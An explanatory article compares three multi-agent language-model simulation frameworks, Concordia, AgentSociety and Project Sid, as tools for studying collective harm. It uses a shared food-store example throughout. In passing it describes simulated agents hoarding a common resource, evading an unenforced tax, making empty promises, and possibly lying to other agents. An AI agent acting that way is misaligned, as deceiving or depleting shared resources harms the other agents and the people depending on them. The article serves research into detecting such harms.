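# Concordia, AgentSociety and Project Sid: how their designs shape experiments on collective harm among language-model agents

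## The three frameworks and what they were built for

Concordia, AgentSociety and Project Sid are systems in which many programs, each driven by a language model, interact in one simulated world. Google DeepMind released Concordia in December 2023, the company Altera published Project Sid in November 2024, and a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing released AgentSociety in February 2025. None of the makers set out mainly to look for harm, but their systems can help researchers find out what goes wrong when large numbers of AI agents interact. That question is becoming a practical one because, according to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), societies of AI agents have begun to emerge and industry already uses weaker forms of them.

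### Agents, and models made of agents

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when a program calls it repeatedly, each time with a role, some memories and a description of what has just happened, and then carries out what the model proposes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the code that writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and keeps track of the agent's state. A framework is the software that runs many agents, the world they share and the clock. The same model can behave quite differently in another harness, so a finding from one framework is always about a model in that setting.

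Researchers simulated societies from the bottom up long before language models existed. In agent-based modelling, they write a rule for each individual, let the individuals interact and observe the pattern that emerges across the population. *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites Thomas Schelling's 1971 work on segregation as one of the method's successes. In Schelling's model, households move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and even mild preferences sort a whole city into separate districts.

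The rules in such models are crude. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSociety* that models of public opinion often reduce a person's views to a number and a conversation to an equation. A language model can replace these rules, so that agents talk to each other in ordinary sentences and respond to situations that nobody foresaw when writing the code. However, researchers can then no longer tell from the code how an agent will behave.

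In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 language-model agents into a small simulated town, with enough freedom to organise a party among themselves. Many later projects reused the design of these agents, especially their memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a full record of an agent's life soon exceeds that limit. The town's agents therefore stored their records outside the model and retrieved the relevant entries for each decision. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues adopted this associative memory for Concordia in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023). Populations stayed small for a while. In late 2024 Altera still reported that the biggest experiments had 25 to 50 agents, leaving aside simulated social networks of up to 18,000 personas, in which the agents could do far less.

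### Collective harm and the shared food store

A collective harm is a bad outcome for a population that arises from interaction among agents and that nobody could predict by testing any one of them alone. Piao and colleagues give the example of a market crash, which comes from traders following one another and can happen even if no single trader is defective.

A shared food store lets one put numbers on the idea. Thirty agents draw on a store that holds at most 300 portions and starts full. In each round every agent takes what it likes, and whatever remains then grows by a fifth, up to the limit. If S is the stock at the start of a round and H is the total that the agents take, then

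next stock = min(300, 1.2 × (S − H)).

One portion feeds an agent for a round, and the agent can put a second into a private reserve. From a full store of 300 portions, the agents can together take 50 a round indefinitely, because the remaining 250 grow back to 300. That is enough for all thirty to eat and for up to twenty of them to save a second portion. If all thirty save one, they take 60 a round, and the store opens the next three rounds with 288, 274 and 256 portions, shrinking by more each time. By the tenth round only about 50 portions are left, so the agents empty the store, and an empty store does not regrow.

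If one of these agents is alone with the full store, it takes two portions, leaving 298, and the store is full again by the next round. A tester would see no problem with this and might even call the agent prudent. The harm appears only when at least 21 agents act this way at the same time.

Harm caused by one faulty agent among sound ones is a different case, even where the damage looks the same. Suppose that each round 29 agents take one portion each and the thirtieth, which is defective, takes 30. Together they take 59 portions a round, and the store runs out in the eleventh round. But a tester who watched the thirtieth agent alone for one round would have seen it take 30 portions, and replacing that agent would save the store.

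Altera's *What is Project Sid?* describes a simulated queen who delegates a task, such as crafting an iron pickaxe, to managers, who pass it on to workers. If one agent in the chain fails to communicate, the others' actions drift further and further from the original goal. The group magnifies a failure that began in one agent. To claim a collective harm, a researcher has to rule out this kind of individual failure, for instance by testing every agent alone beforehand, or by replacing the suspected agent with a sound one and rerunning the simulation.

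The store works at any population size as long as its capacity stays at ten portions per agent. With 3,000 agents it holds 30,000 portions, and ruin still begins once more than two thirds of the agents regularly take a second portion.

### Concordia

Concordia is a code library that researchers use to build their own simulations. In each simulation, an agent called the Game Master decides the outcome of the other agents' attempted actions, a role that Vezhnevets and colleagues borrowed from tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons. They intended the library for social scientists to run experiments and for developers to test real apps and assistants on simulated users or generate artificial data. Their examples include a dispute over damaged property and a small-town election in which one agent runs a smear campaign against a candidate. Concordia's package page now lists AI safety and ethics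 among its uses, along with economics and cognitive neuroscience.

*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas et al., July 2025) presented a redesign of Concordia modelled on modern video game engines. Every agent, as well as the Game Master, became a container for interchangeable components. The paper distinguishes three groups of users: those who want to compare AI systems under fair conditions, those who want a good story, and those who want a faithful model of some part of society. A study of collective harm would combine the aims of the first and third groups, because it needs controlled, repeatable conditions but measures what happens to the population rather than how the agents rank.

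According to the 2025 paper, Concordia's architecture allows anything from a dialogue between two actors to an economy with thousands of agents. The ready-made examples are at the small end of that range. The one on the package page has four friends snowed in at a pub, two of them quarrelling over a crashed car. The United Nations University, which offers a form-based tool for building Concordia simulations, says the standard examples have two to four agents and that even these take 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python.

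Concordia's code is public, and users connect it to a language model of their choice. Google DeepMind (2026) released version 2.4.0 on 6 March 2026, and it was still the current version in late November.

### AgentSociety

AgentSociety began as a simulated city. Its agents commute, work, shop and send each other messages in an environment built from real map data, with firms, a bank and a government that levies taxes. Piao and colleagues wanted a testbed where social scientists and policymakers could try experiments that would be too costly or ethically doubtful with real people. They reported more than 10,000 agents and 5 million interactions. They also gave an average of 500 interactions per agent per day, so the total covers about one simulated day for the full population.

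AgentSociety used its simulated city to study political polarisation, the spread of inflammatory messages, a universal basic income, a hurricane and urban sustainability. The first two are clearly collective harms. But the agents stand in for people, and the researchers counted a result as a success when it matched real human behaviour.

The figure of 30,000 agents comes from Zhang and colleagues, who presented the software at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025. They tested its speed, averaging measurements over ten rounds, or 50 simulated minutes. The test showed that a population of that size can run faster than real time, but it was too short to show what such a population does over weeks.

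AgentSociety now refers to two rather different products. The original's documentation recommends AgentSociety 2 for new users and keeps the older version, 1.x, for existing city projects. AgentSociety 2 is a general research platform. Its "AI Social Scientist" helps with literature, hypotheses and analysis, while simulated participants act in environments that researchers assemble from modules. Its makers described it in a paper in July 2026, the same month the journal *iFuture* accepted the original AgentSociety paper by Piao and colleagues.

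Both versions are public. The AgentSociety 2 package had reached version 2.1.5 by June 2026, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It includes several classic games as examples, including "Commons Tragedy", which closely resembles the food store. The figures of 10,000 and 30,000 agents are for the city simulator and may not apply to the new software.

### Project Sid

Altera described its mission as building "digital humans", and reasoned that this required building societies for them. *Project Sid*, its technical report of 31 October 2024, treats the ability to live and make progress within a civilisation as the ultimate benchmark for an AI agent. The agents live in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, craft tools and build. Each agent runs on PIANO, an architecture in which about ten modules work at the same time.

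Altera's measurements follow from that purpose. The company counted the items that agents collected, checked whether they settled into distinct occupations, and tracked how well they followed tax laws and how far jokes and a parody religion spread. Altera reported the results as progress, but some of them are also useful for studying harm, because a group that spreads a parody religion can presumably spread harmful ideas too.

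Altera gave the scale as 10 to more than 1,000 agents, but most of the experiments had 50 or fewer, and the largest run it analysed had 500. Above 1,000, the game server could not keep up and agents sporadically stopped responding. Later accounts describe larger runs than those Altera analysed. Prosus (2025), an investor in the company, wrote of 1,000 agents working together for hours, and PYMNTS's *Is ‘Shortcut’ the New Excel?* described thousands that developed professions and followed laws.

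Unlike the other two, Project Sid has no current version. Altera, the company behind *Project Sid* (2024), turned its agents from games to general computer use at the end of 2024, took the name Fundamental Research Labs, and announced 33 million dollars of new funding in August 2025. Its products are Fairies, an assistant for everyday desktop tasks, and Shortcut, an agent for spreadsheets. Its co-founder Christie (2026) was still promoting Shortcut in February 2026, in *The Excel AI Revolution Has Started*. In June 2025 the public repository for Project Sid held the report, a short introduction and a picture, but no code, so outsiders who want to repeat an experiment have to rebuild the system from its description.

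### What the original purposes mean for a study of harm

The agents in Concordia and AgentSociety are meant to resemble people, and it is hard to establish whether they do. Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field had no agreed standard for judging when simulated results apply to human life, and that finding the conditions under which they do was its highest priority. A study of harm among AI agents avoids part of this problem because it is about the agents themselves.

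The simulated agents must instead resemble the agents that companies deploy, in both model and harness. The published work is now dated in this respect. Project Sid depended on GPT-4o, and the 30,000-agent test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model; both models date from 2024. Their results can show that a kind of harm is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often today's agents would cause it.

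The frameworks have aged less than the models, since a researcher can put a newer model into the same design. The three frameworks differ in four design choices.

| | Who decides what happens | How an agent thinks | When agents act | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia | Game Master: language model plus code | Interchangeable components feed one action | In turns, all at once, or freely | Several per action |
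| AgentSociety (1.x) | Coded city, messaging and economy | Needs and emotions drive behaviour | Rounds of 300 simulated seconds | About one per agent per round in the speed test |
| Project Sid | Minecraft server | Parallel modules, one controller | Real time, no turns | Continuous, from several modules |

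## Who decides what happens in the simulated world

A language-model agent produces text, so another part of the framework has to turn a sentence like "I take two portions from the store" into an event. In Concordia, another language-model agent does most of this work. Ordinary programs do it in AgentSociety's city, and the Minecraft server does it in Project Sid. The difference is important for a study of harm because, if a food store runs empty, the researcher needs to know that the agents emptied it and that the cause was not a bookkeeping error.

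### Concordia's Game Master

In the 2023 version of Concordia, the agents and the Game Master exchange plain English sentences. According to Vezhnevets and colleagues, the Game Master has to keep answering four questions:

1. What is the state of the world?
2. Given that state, what event results from the agent's attempt?
3. What do the agents observe of the event?
4. What does the event do to the grounded variables?

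Grounded variables are quantities the framework records explicitly, such as money, possessions or votes. The rest of the world exists only as text, most of it in the Game Master's memory.

The event comes from a random draw:

eₜ ∼ p(· | fᵉ(zₜ), aₜ)

Here aₜ is the action an agent attempts at step t, such as "Alice takes two portions", and zₜ is the set of current texts from the Game Master's components. Each component describes one aspect of the world, such as the stock or where everyone is. The function fᵉ arranges these texts into a prompt, and p is the language model's probability distribution over continuations of that prompt. The dot stands for the continuation, and ∼ means that the framework samples one from this distribution. The result eₜ is the event statement, such as "Alice takes two portions while Bob watches".

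The Game Master adds this statement to its memory and updates its components, which gives zₜ₊₁. Then it draws what agent i gets to know:

oⁱₜ₊₁ ∼ p(· | fᵒ(zₜ₊₁))

In this formula oⁱₜ₊₁ is the observation for agent i, and fᵒ arranges the component texts used to produce it. If the Game Master judges that an agent did not notice the event, it sends that agent nothing. So Bob, who was standing at the store, learns about Alice's two portions, but Carla, who was at home, does not. This step determines whether hoarding goes unnoticed, and agents can't object to hoarding they don't know about.

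Both formulas draw from a probability distribution, so the same action in the same situation can have a different outcome the next time. Neither formula contains rules of arithmetic, such as 250 minus two is 248. A researcher who needs such a rule adds a grounded variable, which Concordia keeps in ordinary Python code. A dedicated component stores the value, updates it after relevant events and describes it in words for the Game Master's prompt. The Game Master can then tell an agent that its action was invalid and, in an economic simulation, stop it from paying more than it has. One of the original examples, "Magic Beans for sale", uses a grounded inventory for a trade in beans.

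The code runs each agent's turn in a fixed order. The Game Master updates its components and sends the agent the information they are allowed to reveal to it. For example, a component that tracks locations reveals only that agent's location. The Game Master then asks the agent to act, and the request can call for an open-ended answer, a choice from a list or a number. Each component receives the attempted action, the Game Master writes the event statement, and each component then receives that statement. Finally, any component can end the episode.

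Components can use differential equations or any other conventional model instead of a language model, as long as they express their state in words. The Game Master can also hand part of the world to a second Game Master for a while. Vezhnevets and colleagues imagine a fishing village where the main clock moves in one-hour steps and a separate Game Master with a faster clock takes over whenever somebody goes fishing. They built something similar for smartphones. If Alice wants to set up a meeting, the phone's Game Master uses the language model to choose the app, the function and the details to fill in, then runs that function as code. A calendar app written this way stores an actual list of meetings.

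### A Game Master built from parts

Since the July 2025 redesign, the Game Master has been built like every other agent, as a container of interchangeable components. Vezhnevets and colleagues call such a container an entity, and they call the software that runs the simulation the engine. The engine uses the same two calls, "observe" and "act", for every entity. When it calls "act", the entity's context components each contribute information, and a single acting component turns this into one action. A player's action might be a move to the store, while a Game Master's action might be a ruling on that player's move.

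The designer decides how much the Game Master's language model can invent. Some Game Masters may let it invent anything, others may restrict it with hard-coded limits, and most will probably combine the two. In a minimal version of the food store, a single component would narrate what happens. A stricter version would track the stock and calculate its regrowth in Python, leaving the model to determine only who saw what.

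Readers who know only that an experiment ran in Concordia therefore know little about the world the agents lived in, so a published result has to include a description of the Game Master. The design also lets researchers keep the same agents, replace the Game Master and run the simulation again as a control. If the store collapses under one Game Master and survives under the other, the agents alone did not cause the collapse.

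Vezhnevets and colleagues call the three groups of users described earlier Evaluationists, who compare AI systems, Dramatists, who want a good story, and Simulationists, who want a faithful model. The names adapt a 2004 classification of tabletop role-players. A Game Master set up for drama is a poor choice for research on harm because it puts a satisfying story above consistent procedure. For example, it might have a shipment of grain arrive just as a village begins to starve, which would prevent the outcome the researcher wanted to count.

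### AgentSociety's coded city

Piao and colleagues write that worlds run by a language model react to what agents do, but that their "realism and objectivity remain questionable". Language models make things up and cannot guarantee correct arithmetic. AgentSociety therefore uses conventional programs for the objective side of life and leaves only the subjective side to the agents' models. It divides the world into urban, social and economic spaces.

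AgentSociety's urban space combines a road map from OpenStreetMap with a commercial database of shops and other destinations. Agents drive, walk, take the bus or call a taxi. A traffic simulator moves them in one-second steps, using standard traffic-engineering formulas for how drivers accelerate and change lanes. Pedestrians stop at red lights, buses keep to a timetable, and a dispatcher sends the nearest free taxi. An agent can request routes and travel times from the simulator before it sets out, but the simulator determines when it arrives, regardless of what the agent says.

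Code even takes part in choosing the destination. The agent first settles what it wants to do, what type of place suits that and how far it is willing to go. A formula known as the gravity model then picks the place. The probability that an agent at location i goes to place j is

Pᵢⱼ = (Sⱼ / Dᵢⱼ^β) / Σₖ (Sₖ / Dᵢₖ^β)

where Sⱼ is the attractiveness of place j, Dᵢⱼ is its distance from i, and β sets how strongly distance deters people. The sum runs over all candidate places k. Take two equally attractive cafés, one a kilometre away and the other two, and set β to 2. The weights are 1 and ¼, so the nearer café gets 80 per cent of the visits. Piao and colleagues chose the formula because it saves model calls and matches how people actually move. It also means that if hundreds of agents crowd into one café, the language model may have had little to do with it.

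The social space consists of a network of relationships and a message system. Each tie to a relative, friend or colleague has a strength from 0 to 100, which can change during the simulation. All contact, whether online or face to face, is a message to a particular agent. Online messages pass through a program called the supervisor before delivery, which can filter them by the researcher's rules and block particular users or connections. The supervisor is convenient for studying harmful content because a researcher can run the same population with and without a ban. Although the code fully controls delivery, it keeps no record of whether messages are true.

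In the economic space, account books record what everyone earns, spends and saves. Firms pay wages and adjust prices, the government takes income tax, and banks pay interest at a rate set by the Taylor rule, a formula that describes how central banks respond to inflation and output. A simulated statistics office calculates GDP, average working hours and consumption.

Piao and colleagues acknowledge that this economy lacks two central parts of a real one, a detailed goods market and a proper labour market. Firms adjust prices to total demand, without competitors or sudden shocks, and agents draw wages without unemployment or pay negotiations. Five months later, Zhang and colleagues reported that firms and workers could end employment during a run, but still listed market mechanisms and firms' decisions as missing. These gaps rule out some of the most interesting economic harms, such as price-fixing,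 because a formula sets the firms' prices. A researcher who wants to study collusion has to build the market first and put language-model agents in charge of the firms.

### The Beijing test

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the coded city makes agents behave more like people. They used the recorded movements of 169 Beijing residents and data on what each person intended to do. They placed simulated residents in either the coded city or a text-only world. In the text-only world, a language model answered three prompts in turn, first naming a suitable type of place, then making up a specific destination and its distance in metres, and finally estimating the travel time.

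The main measure was the radius of gyration, or how widely a person's movements spread around their average position. Somebody who divides the day equally between a home and an office 10 kilometres apart has a radius of 5 kilometres. The scores below are errors that show how far the simulated population departs from the real one, so lower is better. Act2Loc, the strongest of the older models in the comparison, generates movements without language-model agents.

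| Error in | Coded city | Text-only world | Act2Loc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of movement | 0.023 | 0.427 | 0.024 |
| Places visited per day | 0.038 | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| Number of intentions per day | 0.073 | 0.158 | 0.131 |
| Sequence of intentions | 0.094 | 0.241 | 0.391 |
| Time spent on each intention | 0.027 | 0.091 | 0.040 |

The coded city cut the error in the radius by a factor of almost 19 and improved the other measures two- to fourfold. This is strong evidence that a language model should not invent a city's geography as it goes along. The model's prompts contained the agent's current location and the type of place the agent was looking for, but no list of places the model had already invented, so the distance to the same supermarket could change from one trip to the next.

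Act2Loc's results help explain the gain. It did nearly as well as the coded city on the radius and the number of places visited, so realistic movement does not require a language model. The agents did better than Act2Loc on the sequence of intentions, even in the text-only world. Most of the realism in where people go seems to come from the map, while the language model seems to account for much of the realism in what they want to do next.

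However, the test does not settle whether coded worlds are better than Game Masters. Only the coded city had real map data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the code from the effect of the data. A fairer test would have compared the coded city with a Game Master that had the same map and kept each agent's position as a grounded variable. The experiment also used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger one might know Beijing's geography better.

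The test leaves nearly all questions about collective harm unanswered. It compared patterns of daily life with recorded ones, and did not require the residents to share something scarce, spread a rumour or react to each other's mistakes. Accurate movement is valuable when harm depends on where people go, as in an epidemic or a blocked evacuation route, but it does not show whether thirty agents will leave enough food in a store.

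### Minecraft as a world

Project Sid used an existing world, Minecraft, where the server determines which objects exist, what players can carry and which materials they need to make something. To mine diamonds, for example, an agent needs an iron pickaxe. To make one, it first has to mine iron with a stone pickaxe and smelt it in a furnace with coal. In one four-hour run reported in *Project Sid*, 49 agents together collected about 320 of the game's roughly 1,000 different items. These counts are more trustworthy than the agents' own accounts because an agent can't get an item just by saying it has one.

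Agents can still have false beliefs about this world. In an example from Altera, an agent named Bob asks another, Abby, for a pickaxe. The part of Abby that generates speech answers "Sure thing!", although the part that selects actions has already set her to go exploring. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he does not have. The server's inventory stays correct throughout, so the researcher's data remains reliable. But the cooperation still fails, because a correct inventory does not prevent agents from misleading each other.

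Minecraft also has no built-in laws. In Altera's tax experiment, a written constitution required agents to put a fifth of their possessions into community chests during short collection periods, and Altera measured what they deposited. No guards enforced the rule, so agents could evade the tax by keeping their things. In AgentSociety's city, the account-book program calculates and collects income tax automatically, so agents cannot evade it. The choice of what to put into code therefore also determines which offences can occur, and researchers can study whether agents break a rule only if breaking it is possible.

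Altera names the agents' lack of vision and spatial reasoning as the project's main limitation. The agents have trouble navigating and building together. This complicates any conclusion about harm, since a village may go hungry because everyone takes too much or because many villagers cannot find the farm. Testing each agent alone on the same map would help distinguish these causes. Piao and colleagues object that rule-based game worlds, though they give objective feedback, miss the complexity of human society. This is a serious problem for a model of Beijing, but it matters less in research on AI agents themselves, which mainly needs a world with firm rules and real scarcity.

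### A language model between agents and code

AgentSociety 2 gives some of the work back to a language model. Its environment is made up of modules, each with a set of coded functions called tools, such as one that reports the weather and another that changes it. According to its *Core Concepts*, agents do not need to know these functions. They put a question or request into words, and a program called the router uses a language model to find the right tools.

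According to the reference pages under *Environment Modules*, AgentSociety 2's default router shows a language model the descriptions of all available tools, and the model writes a short Python program that calls the ones it needs. A safety check rejects programs that try to access the file system or the network, among other things. If the program passes, the router runs it and returns the result with a status such as "success", "in progress" or "fail". Each tool is labeled as read-only or able to change the world, and each module records every call with its inputs, result and time.

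This makes AgentSociety somewhat more like Concordia, because a language model again interprets what an agent says and can misread a request or pick the wrong tool. But the model writes only the tool call, and the tool's code determines the effect, whereas a Game Master without grounded variables makes up the effect as well. Concordia's simulated phone already worked much like this in 2023, with a model selecting a function and code carrying it out.

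Other projects divide the work similarly. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes game masters that interact with a coded social media platform through a fixed list of functions. Researchers can replace the platform with another environment, though other parts of the simulation may then need small changes. *ABSClaw* (2026) applies the idea earlier, when the simulated world is being built. Its language model has to assemble the rules from 26 fixed operations, whereas many systems have the model write a whole simulator as free-form code. The restriction leaves the model fewer ways to get the basic mechanics wrong.

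### Taking thirty units from a store of ten

A simple case brings out the differences. A store holds 10 units, and an agent announces that it has taken 30.

In Concordia without a grounded variable, the announcement goes to the Game Master as an attempted action. If the prompt mentions that only 10 units are left, a good model will usually reject the action, but nothing forces it to. If it writes "Alice carries off 30 units", the sentence enters its memory, and later events build on it. Even rare mistakes add up. If the Game Master gets the stock wrong in one action out of a hundred, a run with thirty agents and ten rounds, or 300 actions, will contain about three errors on average. The chance of a run without any is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

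With a grounded variable, Python code tracks the stock, and the researcher has to decide how the code handles a request for more than remains. In the food store described earlier, where whatever remains grows by a fifth each round, the same greedy request can have very different results depending on that decision. For example, an agent might request 30 units when only 10 remain. If the code rejects the request, the 10 units grow to 12 by the next round. If it hands over the 10 units, the store stays empty permanently. If the code has no check, the stock falls to minus 20, and the growth rule then takes it to minus 24.

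It is also safer to check an attempted action before the Game Master writes the event statement, so that the prompt already includes any shortage. A component that acts only afterwards can keep the stock correct but leave a false statement in place. The recorded stock may be 10, for example, while every agent who was present has heard that Alice took 30 and may start hoarding in response. Asking the agent for a number also means that the code doesn't have to extract one from a sentence.

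AgentSociety's original city has account books but no food store, so the nearest equivalent is an agent with 10 coins that claims to have spent 30. The claim alone changes no account. If the agent's software submits a payment of 30, the result depends on whether the account-book code sets a lower limit on balances, which a researcher should test before the first run. The agent can still message its friends about the purchase, and the supervisor will deliver the message unless a rule blocks it.

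Minecraft itself enforces physical limits. An agent that opens a chest with 10 loaves can take at most 10, whatever it says in the chat. If it gives a false number, the danger is in what other agents do after hearing it, as with Bob's pickaxe.

In AgentSociety 2, the router's model would translate the request into a call to a tool, perhaps one named "take", with the amount set to 30. The outcome then depends on whether the tool's developer anticipated this case. AgentSociety 2's tutorial on writing modules, also titled *Environment Modules*, contains a sample module with a capacity of 100 and a tool called "allocate", which records any amount an agent asks for without comparing it with the capacity. The sample is only meant to show how a module saves its data, but anyone who copied it to study scarcity would have a store that never runs out.

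Some of the optional routers can also distort the result, less obviously, because they work in a loop: the model calls a tool, reads the outcome and tries again until it judges the task complete. After a refusal, such a model could well try again with 10. The second attempt would then succeed, and the store would be empty because of a decision the agent never made. The call history would show both attempts, but the model-written summary that researchers can switch on in the default router might not.

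| Design | What settles the amount | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia, no grounded variable | Language model | Impossible amounts become part of the story |
| Concordia, grounded variable | Python code | Story and recorded stock disagree |
| AgentSociety city | Account-book code | Missing lower limit; false messages to others |
| Project Sid | Minecraft server | False statements in chat |
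| AgentSociety 2 | Tool code, called by a model-written program | Missing check; router alters the request |

In all these designs, a researcher should store the attempted action, the recorded change in stock and what the other agents heard about it. A researcher who stores only the change in stock can't tell panic over a false rumour from greed.

Coded worlds handle this case well, but they do worse when an agent tries something that nobody programmed. For example, an agent might post a guard at the store and charge the others for entry. A Game Master can decide what happens next, perhaps sensibly. AgentSociety 2 has no tool for guarding a store unless somebody wrote one, and its router should report the request as unsupported. In Minecraft, an agent can stand in front of the chest, but the fee would exist only as an agreement among the agents. A purely coded world can therefore make a population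 look safer than it is, because the harmful action was never available. For most experiments on scarcity, a Concordia Game Master probably works best if it leaves the stock and its regrowth to code and rules only on actions that the code does not cover.

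## How an agent turns experience into action

In all three frameworks, an agent relies mostly on a language model to choose an action to attempt, which a Game Master or a server then rules on. The text given to the model differs greatly between frameworks. The example here is Alice, one of the thirty agents who live off the food store. The store holds 250 portions, she has just watched Bob take two, and she can now take one or two herself.

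### Concordia: components and three questions

A Concordia agent has a long-term memory, m, which is a growing set of sentences about everything it has observed, including "Bob took two portions". It also has a working memory, z, which holds one short text from each component. Vezhnevets and colleagues define the agent by two random draws from a language model. In the notation introduced for the Game Master, one draw brings the text of component i up to date:

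zⁱₜ₊₁ ∼ p(· | fⁱ(zₜ, mₜ))

The function fⁱ turns the current component texts and the memories into a question, such as "How worried is Alice about the store?", and the model's answer becomes the component's new text. The other draw produces the action:

aₜ ∼ p(· | fᵃ(zₜ))

Here fᵃ arranges the component texts into a prompt, in the simplest case by placing them one after another, and the model continues it with what Alice does next. The two draws differ only in that the Game Master treats the second result as an attempt to do something in the world.

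The formula for the action does not contain the memory m, so an agent's past affects what it does only through its components. If none of Alice's components retrieves the memory of Bob taking two portions, the model that chooses her action does not receive that information, even though it is stored in her memory. A researcher who sees a population tolerate a hoarder should therefore check what the components retrieved before concluding that the agents didn't mind.

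One of Concordia's original examples, the four friends snowed in at a pub, uses just three components. They come from James March and Johan Olsen, who proposed that people generally act as though they had answered three questions:

1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. What kind of person am I?
3. How does someone like me behave in circumstances like these?

For Alice, the first answer might be that neighbours are starting to hoard, the second that she is a careful mother of two, and the third that a careful mother would put something aside. Given these answers, the language model is likely to continue with "Alice takes two portions".

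This agent never compares what would happen to the store under each choice. Vezhnevets and colleagues write that there is "no utility function under the hood". The agent does what seems appropriate for someone like Alice, which may not be what serves her best. Thirty such agents could ruin the store without any of them having weighed an extra portion against that risk, or save it simply because the model associates villagers with sharing. A sentence about Alice's character may influence the result as much as the number of portions left.

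Some components need no language model. A hunger component can count calories in ordinary code and report the result in words. Components can also use each other's output, so that a planning component takes the agent's goal into account and revises the plan only when a new observation makes it outdated. The designer decides how often each component updates. An agent whose plan rarely changes behaves more consistently, but it might keep hoarding long after the store has recovered.

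A separate procedure creates Alice's character before the simulation starts. The researcher supplies facts such as age and gender, and traits, which can be as informal as "very rude". A language model turns these into a backstory and then into formative memories from different ages. In 2023 Vezhnevets and colleagues had not yet tested whether the resulting agents show the traits. A study that compares selfish with generous villagers should test this first, because describing an agent as selfish in the prompt doesn't guarantee that it will behave selfishly.

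Vezhnevets and colleagues note that because the 2025 redesign gives each agent a single acting component, a researcher can replace the part that decides what Alice does without changing her memories or worries.

Because the components produce written text, a researcher can also audit an agent's actions. The software can store z and the action at every step, and a person can then check whether the action was reasonable given those texts. If it was not, Vezhnevets and colleagues attribute the fault to the language model, and otherwise to the components. Suppose one of Alice's components output text saying that food was nearly gone when the store still held 250 of its 300 portions. Taking two portions would then be reasonable, and the researcher should repair the component. Such an audit finds the faulty model call but does not explain what happened inside the model during that call.

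### AgentSociety: needs and emotions

AgentSociety's designers made most of these choices in advance. According to Piao and colleagues, an agent's memory has three parts. The profile contains stable facts such as age, education and personality, while the status contains changing ones such as current needs and finances. The stream memory is a timeline with an event track for what happened and a perception track for what the agent thought about it. In Alice's case, "Bob took two portions" would go on the event track with a time and place, and "people are getting greedy" would go on the perception track with a link to that event.

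After an event, the agent picks a keyword for its emotional state, writes a sentence about it, and rates its sadness, joy, fear, disgust, anger and surprise from 0 to 10. It also keeps a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports or opposes a topic. These scores affect its later choices and the tone of its messages.

AgentSociety's agents act mainly to meet their needs. The system ranks these needs roughly as the psychologist Abraham Maslow did, from food and rest through safety and company to personal growth, and updates the ranking in response to events. An agent takes its most pressing need, plans how to satisfy it and carries out the steps. It then learns whether they worked, records the event and its reaction, and updates its emotions and needs. The planning stage draws on the theory of planned behaviour, which explains an intention by a person's attitude to an action, the social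 norms around it and how feasible it seems. Vezhnevets and colleagues had sketched how to build the same theory in Concordia, with one component for each of these influences, but researchers using Concordia can leave it out.

Piao and colleagues illustrate the cycle with an office worker's day. The agent goes to work at eight to meet its need for safety, and its recorded emotion for the morning is resentment. Hunger becomes its most pressing need at 12:30. An hour later it wants company, so it browses social networks and messages a friend. After four more hours of work, which include a budget and a visit to branch offices, it goes home, eats, plays video games and sleeps.

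If a researcher added the food store to this city, hunger would send Alice there and she would eat one portion. Her next unmet need might well be safety, and a second portion would be an easy way to satisfy it. If there were several stores, the gravity formula described earlier would determine which one she visited, without a model call. Her economic choices are even more limited. She decides how inclined she is to work and to spend, and these two inclinations determine her hours, income and monthly budget. She can overspend, but she cannot commit a fraud that nobody programmed.

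Other researchers have combined the same theories. *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) uses Maslow's needs for motivation and the theory of planned behaviour for planning, and adds a module for learning from others. It, too, aims to simulate human behaviour realistically.

### Project Sid: parallel modules and a controller

PIANO, the agent design in *Project Sid*, has modules that run in parallel at different speeds. They all read from and write to one shared record, the agent state. They include modules for memory, goals, speech and physical skills. A social-awareness module interprets other agents' behaviour, and an action-awareness module compares what the agent expected to happen with what happened.

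Action awareness addresses a common failure. A language model playing a villager may say it is eating a bagel when it has none. This claim enters later prompts, and the agent concludes it no longer needs food. Comparing the claim with the agent's inventory can stop the error before it spreads.

Running modules in parallel can also make an agent's speech inconsistent with its actions. When Bob said "give me a pickaxe", Abby made an empty promise because her speech and her actions came from separate model calls. A single call for both would prevent this, but Altera expected that solution to fail once an agent also had to control its gaze, face and limbs. PIANO instead has a cognitive controller, which receives a filtered summary of the agent state, makes one high-level decision and broadcasts it to the other modules. The speech module has to take that decision into account, so if the controller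 has decided that Abby will explore, she should tell Bob that she is busy.

At the food store, Alice's social module might lower her opinion of Bob while her goal module proposes stockpiling food. The controller reads a summary of both modules' output and decides that Alice will take two portions. Her skill module then opens the chest, and her speech module answers anyone who asks about it.

The designers choose what the filter lets through. Altera says it can make agents highly sociable by always letting social information through. If the filter let through Bob's behaviour but not the stock level, Alice would respond to her neighbours but not to the scarcity, and a researcher might mistake this for greed spreading between agents.

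The controller's decision also helps distinguish deceit from confusion. Suppose Alice promises to take one portion and takes two. She lied if the controller had decided to promise one and take two, but if it had decided to take one, her modules failed to coordinate. The chat and inventory are the same in both cases, so a study of deception must also save the controller's decision.

### What Altera's ablations measured

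Altera first tested 25 agents individually, placing them too far apart to interact, with empty inventories and instructions to explore and gather items. Agents with the full PIANO design collected an average of 17 different items in 30 minutes. Some collected fewer than five and the best collected 30 to 40, mainly because some started in resource-rich areas and others in caves. Agents without action awareness collected fewer on average across five repeats. The full design reached this level only with GPT-4o, the newest model Altera used, so the benefit of a module may be quite different with a model from 2026.

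The next experiments tested social perception. In a closed room, a character named Lila was affectionate towards an agent, then annoyed, then affectionate again. The agent's view of her followed these changes, but not when Altera removed the social-awareness module.

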